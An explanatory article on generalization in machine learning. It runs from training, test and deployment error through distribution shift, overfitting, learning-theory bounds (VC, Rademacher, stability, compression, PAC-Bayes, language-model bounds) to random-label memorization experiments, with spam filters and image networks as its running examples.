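# Training error and generalization error: how models can memorize their data and still fail in deployment

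## What training, test and deployment error measure

Training error is the share of mistakes a machine-learning model makes on the examples used to build it. Generalization error is the share it can be expected to make on new examples from the same source. A model with enough room to store its examples can reproduce every answer in them and still do badly on new ones. A model that does well on new examples in the laboratory can also do badly after deployment in a hospital or an email inbox, because the cases there differ from the ones its developers collected. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the fundamental problem of machine learning, and arguably of all statistics, as finding patterns that hold beyond the sample.

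A model can perform worse than expected for several different reasons, which are often confused. It may have fitted chance patterns in its training sample. Its developers may have tuned it to the test or let test questions leak into the training data. The data may also have changed between training and use. These problems need different remedies. For example, more data of the same kind helps when a model has fitted chance patterns, but it doesn't fix a leaked test.

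### The four errors

A model, for this purpose, is a function f. It takes an input x, say the text of an email, and returns a prediction f(x), say "spam". The right answer y is the label. A loss function L puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the share of mistakes. The training set S holds n labeled examples, and training is the search for a function whose average loss on S is low:

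$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

This average is the training error. Anyone who has the data can calculate it exactly.

Behind the training set stands a source, which theorists write as a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and labels. For a spam filter, P is whatever fills the inboxes where the developers collected their mail: who writes, in what words, and how much of it is spam. The usual assumption is that each example is an independent draw from P. The generalization error is the expected loss on one more draw:

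$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(y, f(x))]$$

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, call this quantity the true risk and note that it can't be calculated in practice because P is almost always unknown. Developers can set some labeled examples aside before training and average the loss over them. This average, the test error, is an estimate of the generalization error.

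Once deployed, the model receives cases from a source Q, which may differ from P. The deployment error R_Q(f) is the expected loss on those cases, and any difference between P and Q is called distribution shift. The University of British Columbia's *Lecture 3* describes deployment error as the one to care about and the others as proxies for it. Deployment error is also the hardest to measure, because incoming mail has no labels.

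The literature uses "generalization error" both for an error rate, as above, and for the gap between two error rates. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use it for the difference between training error and test error, and Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, note that the gap is sometimes called by this name. "A generalization error of 1%" could therefore describe a model that is wrong in 1% of cases, or one that is wrong on 30% of its training data and 31% of everything else. Here generalization error always means the error rate, and the difference R_P(f) − R_S(f) is the generalization gap. Bandeira and colleagues caution that test error minus training error is only a proxy for this gap, because a test set is a finite sample, may have been used before, and may come from a different source.

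### Two spam filters

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a filter that memorizes every email its user has marked as spam and discards only exact matches. In a hypothetical example, a lookup table stores 1,000 labeled emails, 300 of them spam. It returns the stored label for any email that matches a stored one and labels every other email "not spam". Its training error is 0%. If 30% of all mail is spam and new messages rarely repeat old ones word for word, the table misses nearly all new spam, so its error on new mail is about 30%, roughly the same as that of a filter that labels everything "not spam".

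Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also describe an alternative, which is to extract a set of words whose appearance in a message suggests spam. Suppose such a rule is wrong on 4% of the training emails and 5% of a held-out test set. A year later, spammers have changed their wording, and the rule is wrong on 18% of emails. These figures are invented, like those in the table, but such changes are common. They mention that spam changes over time and that a spammer may try to mislead the filter's designer.

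### Splitting the deployment error into parts

Deployment error breaks up as follows:

$$R_Q(f) = R_S(f) + [R_P(f) - R_S(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$$

Deployment error is the sum of training error, the generalization gap, and whatever error distribution shift adds. This is true by definition, since the extra terms cancel. Hardt and Recht call the shorter version, which stops at generalization error, "tautological, yet important", because once training has reduced the training error, only the gap remains to worry about. In deployment, distribution shift can also add error, even when the gap is small.

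The table shows the identity applied to the invented filters, assuming that spam still makes up 30% of mail after a year and that the word rule's generalization error equals its test error.

| Filter | Training error | Generalization gap | Added by shift | Deployment error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything "not spam" | 30% | 0 points | 0 points | 30% |
| Lookup table | 0% | 30 points | 0 points | 30% |
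| Word rule | 4% | 1 point | 13 points | 18% |

The filter that calls everything "not spam" has no gap but is useless. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) makes the same point about an untrained neural network, which does about equally badly on training and test data, so its gap is small even though its error can be very large. The lookup table does no worse on the new wording because it had no rule for spammers to get around. The word rule loses 13 points but is still the best of these filters.

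Shift can also reduce error. If next year's spam were cruder than this year's, the word rule would do better in deployment than on its test. UBC tells students to expect error to rise from training to test to deployment, which is reasonable, but it doesn't always happen.

A held-out test measures the sum of the training error and the generalization gap. It works because the developers choose the model before they use the test emails. *Generalization* explains that measuring the error is then the same as estimating any average from a random sample. The training error can't be treated this way, because the training procedure picked the model for doing well on the training emails.

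A larger test set measures the error rate more precisely. With an error rate p and m test emails, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/m). For a 5% error rate and 1,000 emails, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the true error rate could easily be 4% or 6%, and the word rule's one-point gap could be due entirely to chance.

No number of test emails from the original source would reveal the later 13-point rise in error, because senders wrote them all before the wording changed. A million such emails would estimate the 5% test error to within a few hundredths of a point but would not help predict the 18% deployment error. Developers can do a little better by training on older mail and testing on newer mail, which includes some of the drift in the test, but only drift that has already happened.

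### Tuning on the test set, and how to avoid it

A test score can also mislead when the mail hasn't changed. Suppose the developers try 200 word rules, each with a true error of 5%, and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the 1,000 test emails. If the rules' mistakes are independent, the chosen rule will have a test error of a little over 3% by luck alone, but it will still be wrong on 5% of new mail. The difference of nearly two percentage points is the adaptivity gap, which is the amount by which a test score overstates a model's performance because developers used that test set to make choices. Real candidate rules resemble one another and share many mistakes, so the gap would be smaller than in this example.

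The identity still holds for the winning rule, but the estimate of that rule's generalization error is wrong, and the score doesn't show it. Testing reveals overfitting to the training data, but *Generalization* warns that developers who overfit the test data have no further check. A public test set that thousands of people reuse for years may become unreliable in the same way.

Developers usually guard against this by dividing the labeled data into three parts. They fit the model on a training set, compare versions and settings on a validation set, and leave the test set alone until they have made every choice. UBC tells students to keep the test set in a "vault" and use it once. In practice, developers are less strict, and some authors swap the terms "validation" and "test". *Generalization* says that most of the experiments in its textbook have no true test set, so the accuracies they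 report are validation accuracies.

With little data, a three-way split leaves too few examples in each part. The common solution is cross-validation. The developers divide the training data into K blocks, usually five or ten, and train K times, each time leaving out a different block and measuring the error on it. They then average the K errors. UBC demonstrates this on a data set of 209 Canadian and American cities, using longitude and latitude to predict the country. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. With at most four questions in a row and ten blocks, the tree classified 84% of the left-out cities correctly on average, but the result for a single block ranged from 71% to 94%. Each block held only 16 or 17 cities, so anyone who had used just one as a validation set could have badly misjudged the tree.

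### Underfitting, overfitting and the U-shaped curve

A model can fit the same cities too little or too much. In UBC's cross-validation, a tree with a single question had an average error of 18.8% on the cities used for training and 21.2% on those left out. A tree with no limit on the number of questions had an average error of 0% on the training cities and 22.0% on those left out.

One question is too few to trace the border, so the small tree makes errors on both training cities and new ones, which is called underfitting. The unlimited tree keeps splitting until it classifies every training city correctly. Some of its splits fit chance features of the training sample, and when this raises the error on new data, it is called overfitting. The two trees do about equally well on new cities, so both training error and error on new cities are needed to tell which tree underfits and which overfits.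 The four-question tree had a lower error than either, about 16%, on a slightly different split of the same data, but with so few cities the difference could be due to chance.

These trees differ in capacity, which is how many different patterns a kind of model can fit. A tree's capacity grows with the number of questions, and a polynomial's grows with its degree. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, provided the points have different x-values. As capacity rises, training error keeps falling. In the classical picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling while the model fits real structure and rising once it mostly fits noise.

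For squared loss, which charges the square of the distance between prediction and truth, Bandeira and colleagues split the expected error on new data into parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \sigma^2$$

If the same kind of model is trained on many different samples, bias is how far the average of those models lies from the truth, and variance is how much they differ from one another. The remaining term, σ², is noise that no model could predict. More capacity usually means less bias and more variance, and the bottom of the U is the point beyond which added capacity raises variance more than it lowers squared bias. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes the lesson a standard textbook draws from the curve, that a model with zero training error is overfit and will typically generalize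 poorly. Large neural networks often reach zero training error and still generalize well.

Developers can move along the curve without switching to another type of model. Regularization is any device in training that favours simpler solutions, and ridge regression is the plainest case. To fit the coefficients θ of a linear model to inputs X and answers y, the developers minimize

$$\|y - X\theta\|^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

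The left-hand term is the squared error on the training data, and the right-hand term is a penalty on large coefficients. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink toward zero, which adds some bias but reduces variance. If λ is too large, the model underfits, even if the true relationship is linear. The best λ depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown, so developers usually choose λ by cross-validation.

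Early stopping has a similar effect, but it works by limiting how long the model trains. A neural network trains in many small steps, and its training error generally keeps falling long after it has learned what is useful. Developers therefore check the error on a validation set periodically, stop training when that error starts to rise, and go back to the version with the lowest validation error. Validation error fluctuates between checks, so a developer who stops at the first increase may stop too soon. The lowest validation error also slightly underestimates the error on new data because it was selected as the best of many results, like the winner's score among the 200 word rules.

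### Why memorizing and overfitting are different claims

Zero training error, memorization and overfitting are different things. A model has memorized an email's label if it gets that email right only because the email was in the training set. The same model retrained without that email would get it wrong. Overfitting means that fitting chance patterns in the training sample has made the model worse on other emails.

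By this definition the lookup table has memorized its 300 spam emails but none of the 700 legitimate ones, which it would call "not spam" even if it had never stored them. Memorizing the spam does not make it any worse on new mail than a filter that stores nothing. Suppose a combined filter returns the table's stored label where there is one and applies the word rule everywhere else. Training error drops from the rule's 4% to 0%, because the combined filter has memorized the 40 emails that the rule gets wrong. Error on new mail stays at 5%, so the generalization gap grows from one percentage point to five, but recipients would notice no difference. If spammers resend some of their old messages, the combined filter does slightly better than the rule alone.

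A model can also overfit without memorizing individual examples. Suppose twelve training emails contain the word "Tuesday" and, by chance, nine of them are spam. Adding "Tuesday" to a rule's list of spam words makes the rule more accurate on the training set but less accurate on new mail, where the word is unrelated to spam. The rule hasn't memorized any single email, because if any one of the nine were removed, eight of the remaining eleven would still be spam and the word would stay on the list.

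Surveys agree that memorization and overfitting differ, but not on how they relate. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites evidence of memorization in networks with no significant difference between training and test error, and concludes that memorization is necessary but not sufficient for overfitting. The "Tuesday" rule is a counterexample, because it shows overfitting without memorization, at least of single labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of how defenses and risks in machine learning interact, lists overfitting without memorization as a separate case and illustrates it with a small network on synthetic data. The illustration supports the claim only weakly, because it measures overfitting by the generalization gap and produces that gap by adding noise to the test records until some of them cross the boundary between the classes. This changes the data after training, so the example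 shows distribution shift.

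## Mathematical bounds on the error on new data

A held-out test estimates a model's generalization error after training. Learning theory tries to limit the same error from the training data alone. Its theorems share a form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{generalization error} \le \text{training error} + \text{penalty}$$

These bounds limit the error on new data to the training error plus a penalty, which is an upper limit on the generalization gap. The bound can fail if the training sample is too unrepresentative, and δ, often 0.05, is the chance of drawing such a sample. Depending on the theorem, the penalty grows with the number of models that training could have chosen, their ability to fit random labels, the influence of a single example on the trained model, or the length of the file needed to store that model. A bound of 100% or more is vacuous, because no error rate can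 exceed 100%.

### One model fixed in advance

Suppose a developer writes a spam rule before looking at any of 1,000 labeled emails. Each email is an independent draw from the source, so the rule's mistakes behave like tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share of mistakes falls well below the true one:

$$\Pr[R_P(f) - R_S(f) \ge t] \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

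Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_P(f) \le R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 emails and 0.55 points for 50,000. It is the same for a rule with three words and a network with a billion weights, as long as the model was fixed before anyone drew the sample, so the formula also works for a test set that developers use once.

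The formula fails for the lookup table of the previous section. The table makes no mistakes on the 1,000 emails it stores, so the formula would limit its generalization error to 3.9%, but the true error is about 30%. Hoeffding's inequality needs the losses on the n emails to be independent, and here each loss depends on the whole sample, because the developer built the table from it. If the developer had built the table from last year's mail and then drawn 1,000 new emails, the formula would hold, and the table would get about 30% of them wrong. *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) concludes that, because the choice of classifier depends on the data, the guarantee has to hold simultaneously for every classifier that could have been chosen.

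### Counting the models that training could have chosen

If there are only k candidates, such a guarantee takes one more step. For each candidate, the chance of a misleading sample is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that the sample is misleading about at least one of them is no more than the sum, k·e^(−2nt²), which is called the union bound. Setting this sum equal to δ gives

$$R_P(f) \le R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln k + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

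for all k candidates simultaneously, and so for whichever one the developers pick.

For the 200 word rules that the developers compared on 1,000 emails, the penalty is 6.4 points. The winner's score in that example was nearly two points better than its true performance, well within the limit. The penalty depends on k only through its logarithm, so a million rules would raise it only to 9.2 points. But some classes of rules are much larger. If a rule may treat any subset of 1,000 words as spam words, there are 2^1000 rules, and the penalty is 59 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 139,000 emails.

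Rules that give each word a real-valued weight form an infinite class, so a bound that depends on ln k is useless for them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting labelings instead of rules. Two rules that label every email in the sample identically have the same training error, so they count as one. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labeling of them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

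A spam filter might plot emails by two measurements, such as length and number of links, and use a straight line to divide spam from the rest. Lines can label three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line. With four points, at least one labeling is always impossible. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension, d, is therefore 3. Once the sample size, n, is larger than d, the number of labelings grows roughly like n^d instead of 2^n. Lines can label 1,000 emails in at most about 167 million of the 2^1000 possible ways. The resulting penalty is of the order of √(d ln n / n).

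In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of this theory, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) present its central theorem, that a class has such a guarantee for every possible source if and only if its VC dimension is finite. They also warn against inferring capacity from the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably placed points and any pattern of above and below, some value of α makes the curve fit that pattern. Developers who don't want to commit to one class can consider several of increasing capacity and choose the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for capacity. This is called structural risk minimization. Ridge regression makes a similar trade-off by penalizing large coefficients.

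The VC dimension ignores the data. Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs and measures how well a class can fit random labels on them. For a class F of classifiers that output +1 or −1, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. The sum compares the classifier's outputs with the coin tosses, and the supremum picks the classifier that matches them best. If some classifier in F can match any sequence of tosses, the complexity is 1. If even the best match is hardly better than guessing, it is close to 0. For the share of wrong answers, the penalty is the average of this quantity over samples plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

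Bandeira and colleagues explain that when a class can't fit noise, its training error is a reliable guide to its error on new data. A low training error means little if the same class would have reached it on random labels. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) notes that Rademacher complexity is never more than a constant times √(d/n). It can be much smaller when the inputs are easy to separate from noise.

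### Why capacity bounds fail for large networks

*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) shows that the VC bound is useful only if the VC dimension is below n/(2 ln n), where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that limit is about 2,300. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, and networks trained on data sets of that size often have millions of weights.

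Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are no more useful. In an experiment described in the next section, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels and got almost no training errors. For such networks the complexity is close to its maximum, so the bound is vacuous. Ordinary training produced these fits, so the set of functions that training can reach is also large, and restricting the theory to that set doesn't solve the problem.

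Sterkenburg and colleagues add an argument from noisy labels. Suppose that even the best possible classifier would disagree with 10% of new labels because the labels contain mistakes. A model that fits its training set perfectly, mistakes included, has a training error of 0% and a generalization error of at least 10%. Its generalization gap is therefore at least ten percentage points however much data it has, and no correct bound on the gap can shrink to zero. They call such bounds vacuous, which is a little strong, because a bound of, say, fifteen points could be correct and still informative. But the argument does rule out, for such a model, the classical picture in which training error and generalization error converge with more data.

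None of this contradicts the theorems. They guarantee good generalization for every source when capacity is small but give no guarantee when it is large, so a high-capacity network may still do well on the sources people care about.

### Stability

Another approach is to analyze the training procedure instead of the class of models. It compares the losses of two models on one training email. The first model is trained on the original data, and the second on the same data with that email replaced by a random new one. The second model has not seen the original email, so the difference between the two losses, averaged over emails and samples, is exactly the expected generalization gap.

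A training procedure has uniform stability β if replacing any single training example changes the loss on any case by at most β. The expected gap between training error and error on new data is then at most β. *Partial differential equation regularization for supervised machine learning* (2019) points out that bounds holding with high probability have the same form as the Rademacher bound, with stability in place of complexity.

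The lookup table has memorized 300 spam emails. If one of them is removed from its training data, the table gets that email wrong, so β is 1, the worst possible value. The rise in loss on a removed email measures how much the table had memorized its label. Averaged over all 1,000 emails, this rise is 300/1,000, which equals the table's gap of 30 points.

Ridge regression is stable because its penalty keeps any one example from moving the coefficients far. With bounded data, β falls in proportion to 1/(λn). Gradient descent, which trains neural networks in many small steps, is provably stable under certain conditions, including a limit on how often training uses each example.

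Uniform stability is a demanding condition, though. Even choosing the better of two fixed rules violates it, because a single email can change which one is chosen when the two are almost tied. The union bound covers that case with a penalty of only 4.3 points for 1,000 emails. A network that can fit any labels also violates uniform stability, because changing one training label and retraining changes the network's prediction for that input.

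All the bounds in this section assume that the training examples and the new cases come from the same source. The word rule that did worse after spammers changed their wording doesn't contradict them, because the new messages no longer met that assumption. Bounds for shifted data require more, as the section on models tested on changed data explains.

### From capacity to compressed size

The union bound gives every candidate an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ. Nothing requires this. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out the proof of a more flexible version, the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, choose a weight π(f) for every possible model, with the weights summing to at most 1. Allow each model a failure probability of π(f)δ. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

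$$e^{-2n\,t(f)^2} = \pi(f)\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t(f) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The total chance of failure is at most the sum of π(f)δ over all models f, which is at most δ. Each model therefore has its own penalty, which is smaller for models with a larger weight and no longer depends on the number of other models.

A file format supplies the weights. If model f takes up C bits in a format where no valid file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−C) sum to at most 1 over all models, and π(f) = 2^(−C) is a legitimate choice. Since ln(1/π(f)) = C ln 2,

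$$R_P(f) \le R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For an ordinary compressed file, making the format comply adds only about 2 ln C to the numerator.

The next table shows the results for a model with 11 million parameters, with δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000. This n is the size of the training set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| How the model is stored | Size in bits | Limit on the gap |
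|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per parameter | 352,000,000 | 49 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 44,000,000 | 17 |
| Compressed to the edge of usefulness | 144,000 | 1.0 |
| Compressed further | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Compressed to about the length of a short paragraph | 1,400 | 0.10 |

A limit of 49 on a quantity that can't exceed 1 gives no information. The bound is still above 1 at four bits per parameter, which is about as far as one can usually round the weights without much harm. It falls below 1 when the model is compressed to less than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. If the model can be compressed to 10,000 bits and still makes few mistakes on the training data, its generalization error is at most 26 percentage points above its training error.

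The same formula distinguishes the two spam filters without a test set. A word rule that lists 20 words out of 1,000 takes about 200 bits, so its penalty is 27 points with 1,000 emails and under three with 100,000. The lookup table has to store 300 spam emails. Even with only a 30-bit fingerprint of each, it needs 9,000 bits. That puts the limit at 1.8, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. More mail never improves the limit, because the table grows as fast as the sample.

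The developers have to fix the file format before they see the data. Otherwise they could design one in which their trained model is the one-bit file "1". A badly chosen format makes the bound loose but still valid. The dependence on format is a weakness, because a model that is short in one format can be long in another. Wilson answers that two programming languages can differ at most by the length of a program that translates between them, which is typically kilobytes at most and negligible next to data sets that can reach terabytes. This is right for a large text collection, but with 50,000 photographs, one extra kilobyte is enough to produce a penalty of about 24 percentage points by itself.

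PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to distributions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training produces a distribution Q over models, the weights chosen in advance form a distribution π, and the bound limits the average error of a model drawn from Q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[R_P(f)] \le \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[R_S(f)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

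KL(Q‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from π. If Q puts all its probability on one model f, the divergence equals ln(1/π(f)), and the result is nearly the countable-hypothesis bound. The bound can be tighter when many neighbouring weight settings do equally well, because spreading Q over them reduces the divergence. Specifying a network's weights to the last decimal place takes many bits, and those bits are unnecessary if the last decimals make no difference.

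Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used these methods to prove, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Such guarantees usually cover the compressed network, not the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) avoids compression by dividing the space of inputs into regions and measuring how the network behaves in each. It obtains non-vacuous bounds for every network it evaluates on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, though the bounds can be loose when the regions fit the data poorly or the sample is small.

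A simpler way to certify a model is to hold some data back for testing. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality adds a penalty of only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error, and the model doesn't need to be compressed. However, a bound computed from the training data lets developers train on all their data. It also gives a reason for the small gap between training error and error on new data, which a test score doesn't.

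### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 11 nats per token, so a bound at or above that value is vacuous.

Two problems prevent the formula above from being applied directly to language models. First, the loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. Mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the predictions limits the loss. The second problem is harder. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so only whole documents can count as independent examples. Large models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so a bound based on documents requires compressing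 the model so severely that it performs very poorly.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, work with a more modest quantity. They keep each training context as it is and ask what the loss would be if the source drew only the next token afresh. For a model with training loss R̂ on D tokens, their bound on this token-wise loss is

$$R \le \hat{R} + c\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{2c} + \text{rounding loss}$$

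Here c is essentially C ln 2 / D, the compressed size per training token. V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2c) term accounts for the mixing with uniform guesses, and the rounding loss is the increase in loss from storing weights with fewer bits.

Compute-optimal training, which splits a computing budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. At three bits per parameter, c is then about 1/9, and the terms add roughly 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of around 2. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for a loss of 2. The guarantee is far from vacuous, but it is very loose, since the gaps people observe in language models trained on fresh data are extremely small.

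Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and 70 million to 12 billion parameters, storing each parameter in four bits. They left out the largest model because its weights did not round properly. The bound improved with model size because the training loss, the variation and the rounding loss all fell. Its two largest terms, c ln V and √(2c), did not fall, since four bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter fix c at the same value for every model. The researchers argued that c should fall as models grow, based on an estimate from training curves that the information in a model grows only with about the square root of its size. This estimate alone does not prove a tighter bound, because it does not produce a file that can be decoded.

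Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, supply a valid code. The idea is to store the history of a model's training in place of its weights. Two models take part. A teacher trains on real text. A student, the model to be compressed, trains only on text that it generates itself:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce from a known seed.
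2. The teacher accepts one of them, by a rule which ensures that the accepted batches are distributed like the teacher's own text.
3. The code records the number of the accepted batch.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

Repeating the training with the untrained student, the seed and the list of numbers reproduces the trained student exactly. Each number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so a step takes almost no bits when the two models' predictions match. An older method, prequential coding, stores the exact training text, including all the detail that no model could have predicted. Storing rounded weights takes the same number of bits per parameter, whether or not the parameter holds anything learned in training.

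For compute-optimal language models, the code takes about one bit per parameter. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 50,000, going from four bits per parameter to one would cut the two largest terms from about 2.0 nats to 0.64. Qiu and colleagues found that their bound is tighter than one based on four-bit rounding, even if rounding is assumed not to hurt the model. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Under compute-optimal training, and excluding the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size, so the bound tightens with scale. For models that predict text character by character, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.8 nats above, because there are only 96 possible characters and each carries less information than a token.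 If the trend continued indefinitely, the certified gap would shrink to zero, but the fit is based on only five model sizes per data set.

The bound also predicts overfitting when data repeat. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass because the penalty then rose faster than the loss fell. Part of that rise comes from the method itself, since the code can only get longer, even when the model forgets what it learned earlier. The bound can also rise while the true error falls, because it is only an upper limit. Still, the calculation estimates when the added information starts to outweigh the improvement in training loss. A parameter count can't provide this estimate because it stays the same throughout training.

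The guarantee applies only to the student, not the teacher. Writing out the code would take time that grows exponentially with the disagreement between the models, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without producing it. This is enough because the theorem only requires that the code exist.

Tighter guarantees are possible when most of the model is fixed in advance. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tune a finished model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so they only have to compress the change to the model. They fine-tune a teacher model without tight restrictions, train a student model to imitate it using very few adjustable values, and round each value to one of five levels. The student keeps 84–97% of the accuracy of standard fine-tuning.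 With 439,000 to 2.5 million training questions per domain, the guaranteed accuracy is 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's.

Zhu and colleagues present this as a step toward certifying specialized models before deployment, and state that the guarantee holds only if deployment questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. The guarantee also requires that the starting model not depend on the fine-tuning questions, which is hard to check because many of these questions come from public collections that could have been in the model's original training data.

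### Certifying a model and explaining it

Wilson concludes from such results that understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization "and it never did". He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain why large networks generalize, because they penalize a network for everything it could have learned. The countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds, which are decades old, depend instead on what the network learned.

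His preferred example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the order of its term. This model has far more capacity than most datasets require. When the data points lie near a simple curve, the model mainly uses the low-order terms and predicts well, but it can also fit pure noise. He calls a preference of this kind, which favors some solutions without ruling any out, a soft inductive bias.

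Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure of generalization must differ between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. Compressed size meets this requirement. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down, and hardly any such labeling has a shorter description. A network that reproduces them must therefore have a compressed file at least about that long. Its penalty is then 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. A network trained on the real labels can have a much shorter file.

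Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that rest on the simplicity of individual models. The classical theorems connect generalization with the simplicity of a whole class. They argue that no such theorem exists for single models, and that appeals to "simplicity" rely on an unstated assumption that nobody has defended. The countable-hypothesis bound is consistent with their argument, even though it penalizes each model according to its length, because it works by counting. There are few short files, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large sample by luck. The bound would hold just as well if someone had assigned the short files to a collection of bizarre models in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about the classical theory, where a small class built entirely out of complicated models keeps every guarantee.

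Wilson is right that old theorems are enough to certify large networks, but the main question remains open, as his critics say. Developers calculate the bound after training, from a model that turned out to be compressible. The theorem doesn't explain why training on photographs or text should produce such a model, when the same network could also produce countless models that fit the data equally well and can't be compressed. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument shows that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

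Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones, which suggests that compressible solutions take up most of the space of weights that fit the data. Almost any search would then find one, so a preference for simple solutions in the training algorithm may not be needed to explain the result. The bias toward compressible solutions seems even stronger in larger networks, and Wilson calls the reason for this a "fascinating open question".

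## Training experiments on networks that fit noise

A large network could store its training examples individually, and the bounds on compressed size don't explain why training usually produces something better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks can store that much. They gave training images random labels, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled an airplane throughout training, and then trained standard networks with the usual settings. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can only get the label right by memorizing it.

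### Random labels and random pixels

The networks memorized nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training data. The four networks in the table had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights each and were trained without regularization. All four had a training error of 0% when trained on the true labels.

| Network | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
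| AlexNet (small version) | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

After training on random labels, the networks had an error of 90% on test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training error was almost useless for predicting test error in these experiments. It was at or near zero for a network that misclassified 14% of test images, for one that misclassified half of them, and for all four networks after training on noise.

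In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomized each label with probability p. As p rose from 0 to 1, training error stayed at zero and test error climbed steadily toward 90%. At intermediate values of p, the networks fit the wrong labels and still learned from the right ones.

The networks also reached zero training error when the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same way, when each image had its own rearrangement, and when the images were pure noise. They began to fit noise images sooner than photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do, so the networks can more easily give them different labels.

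On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. It did no better than guessing on test images.

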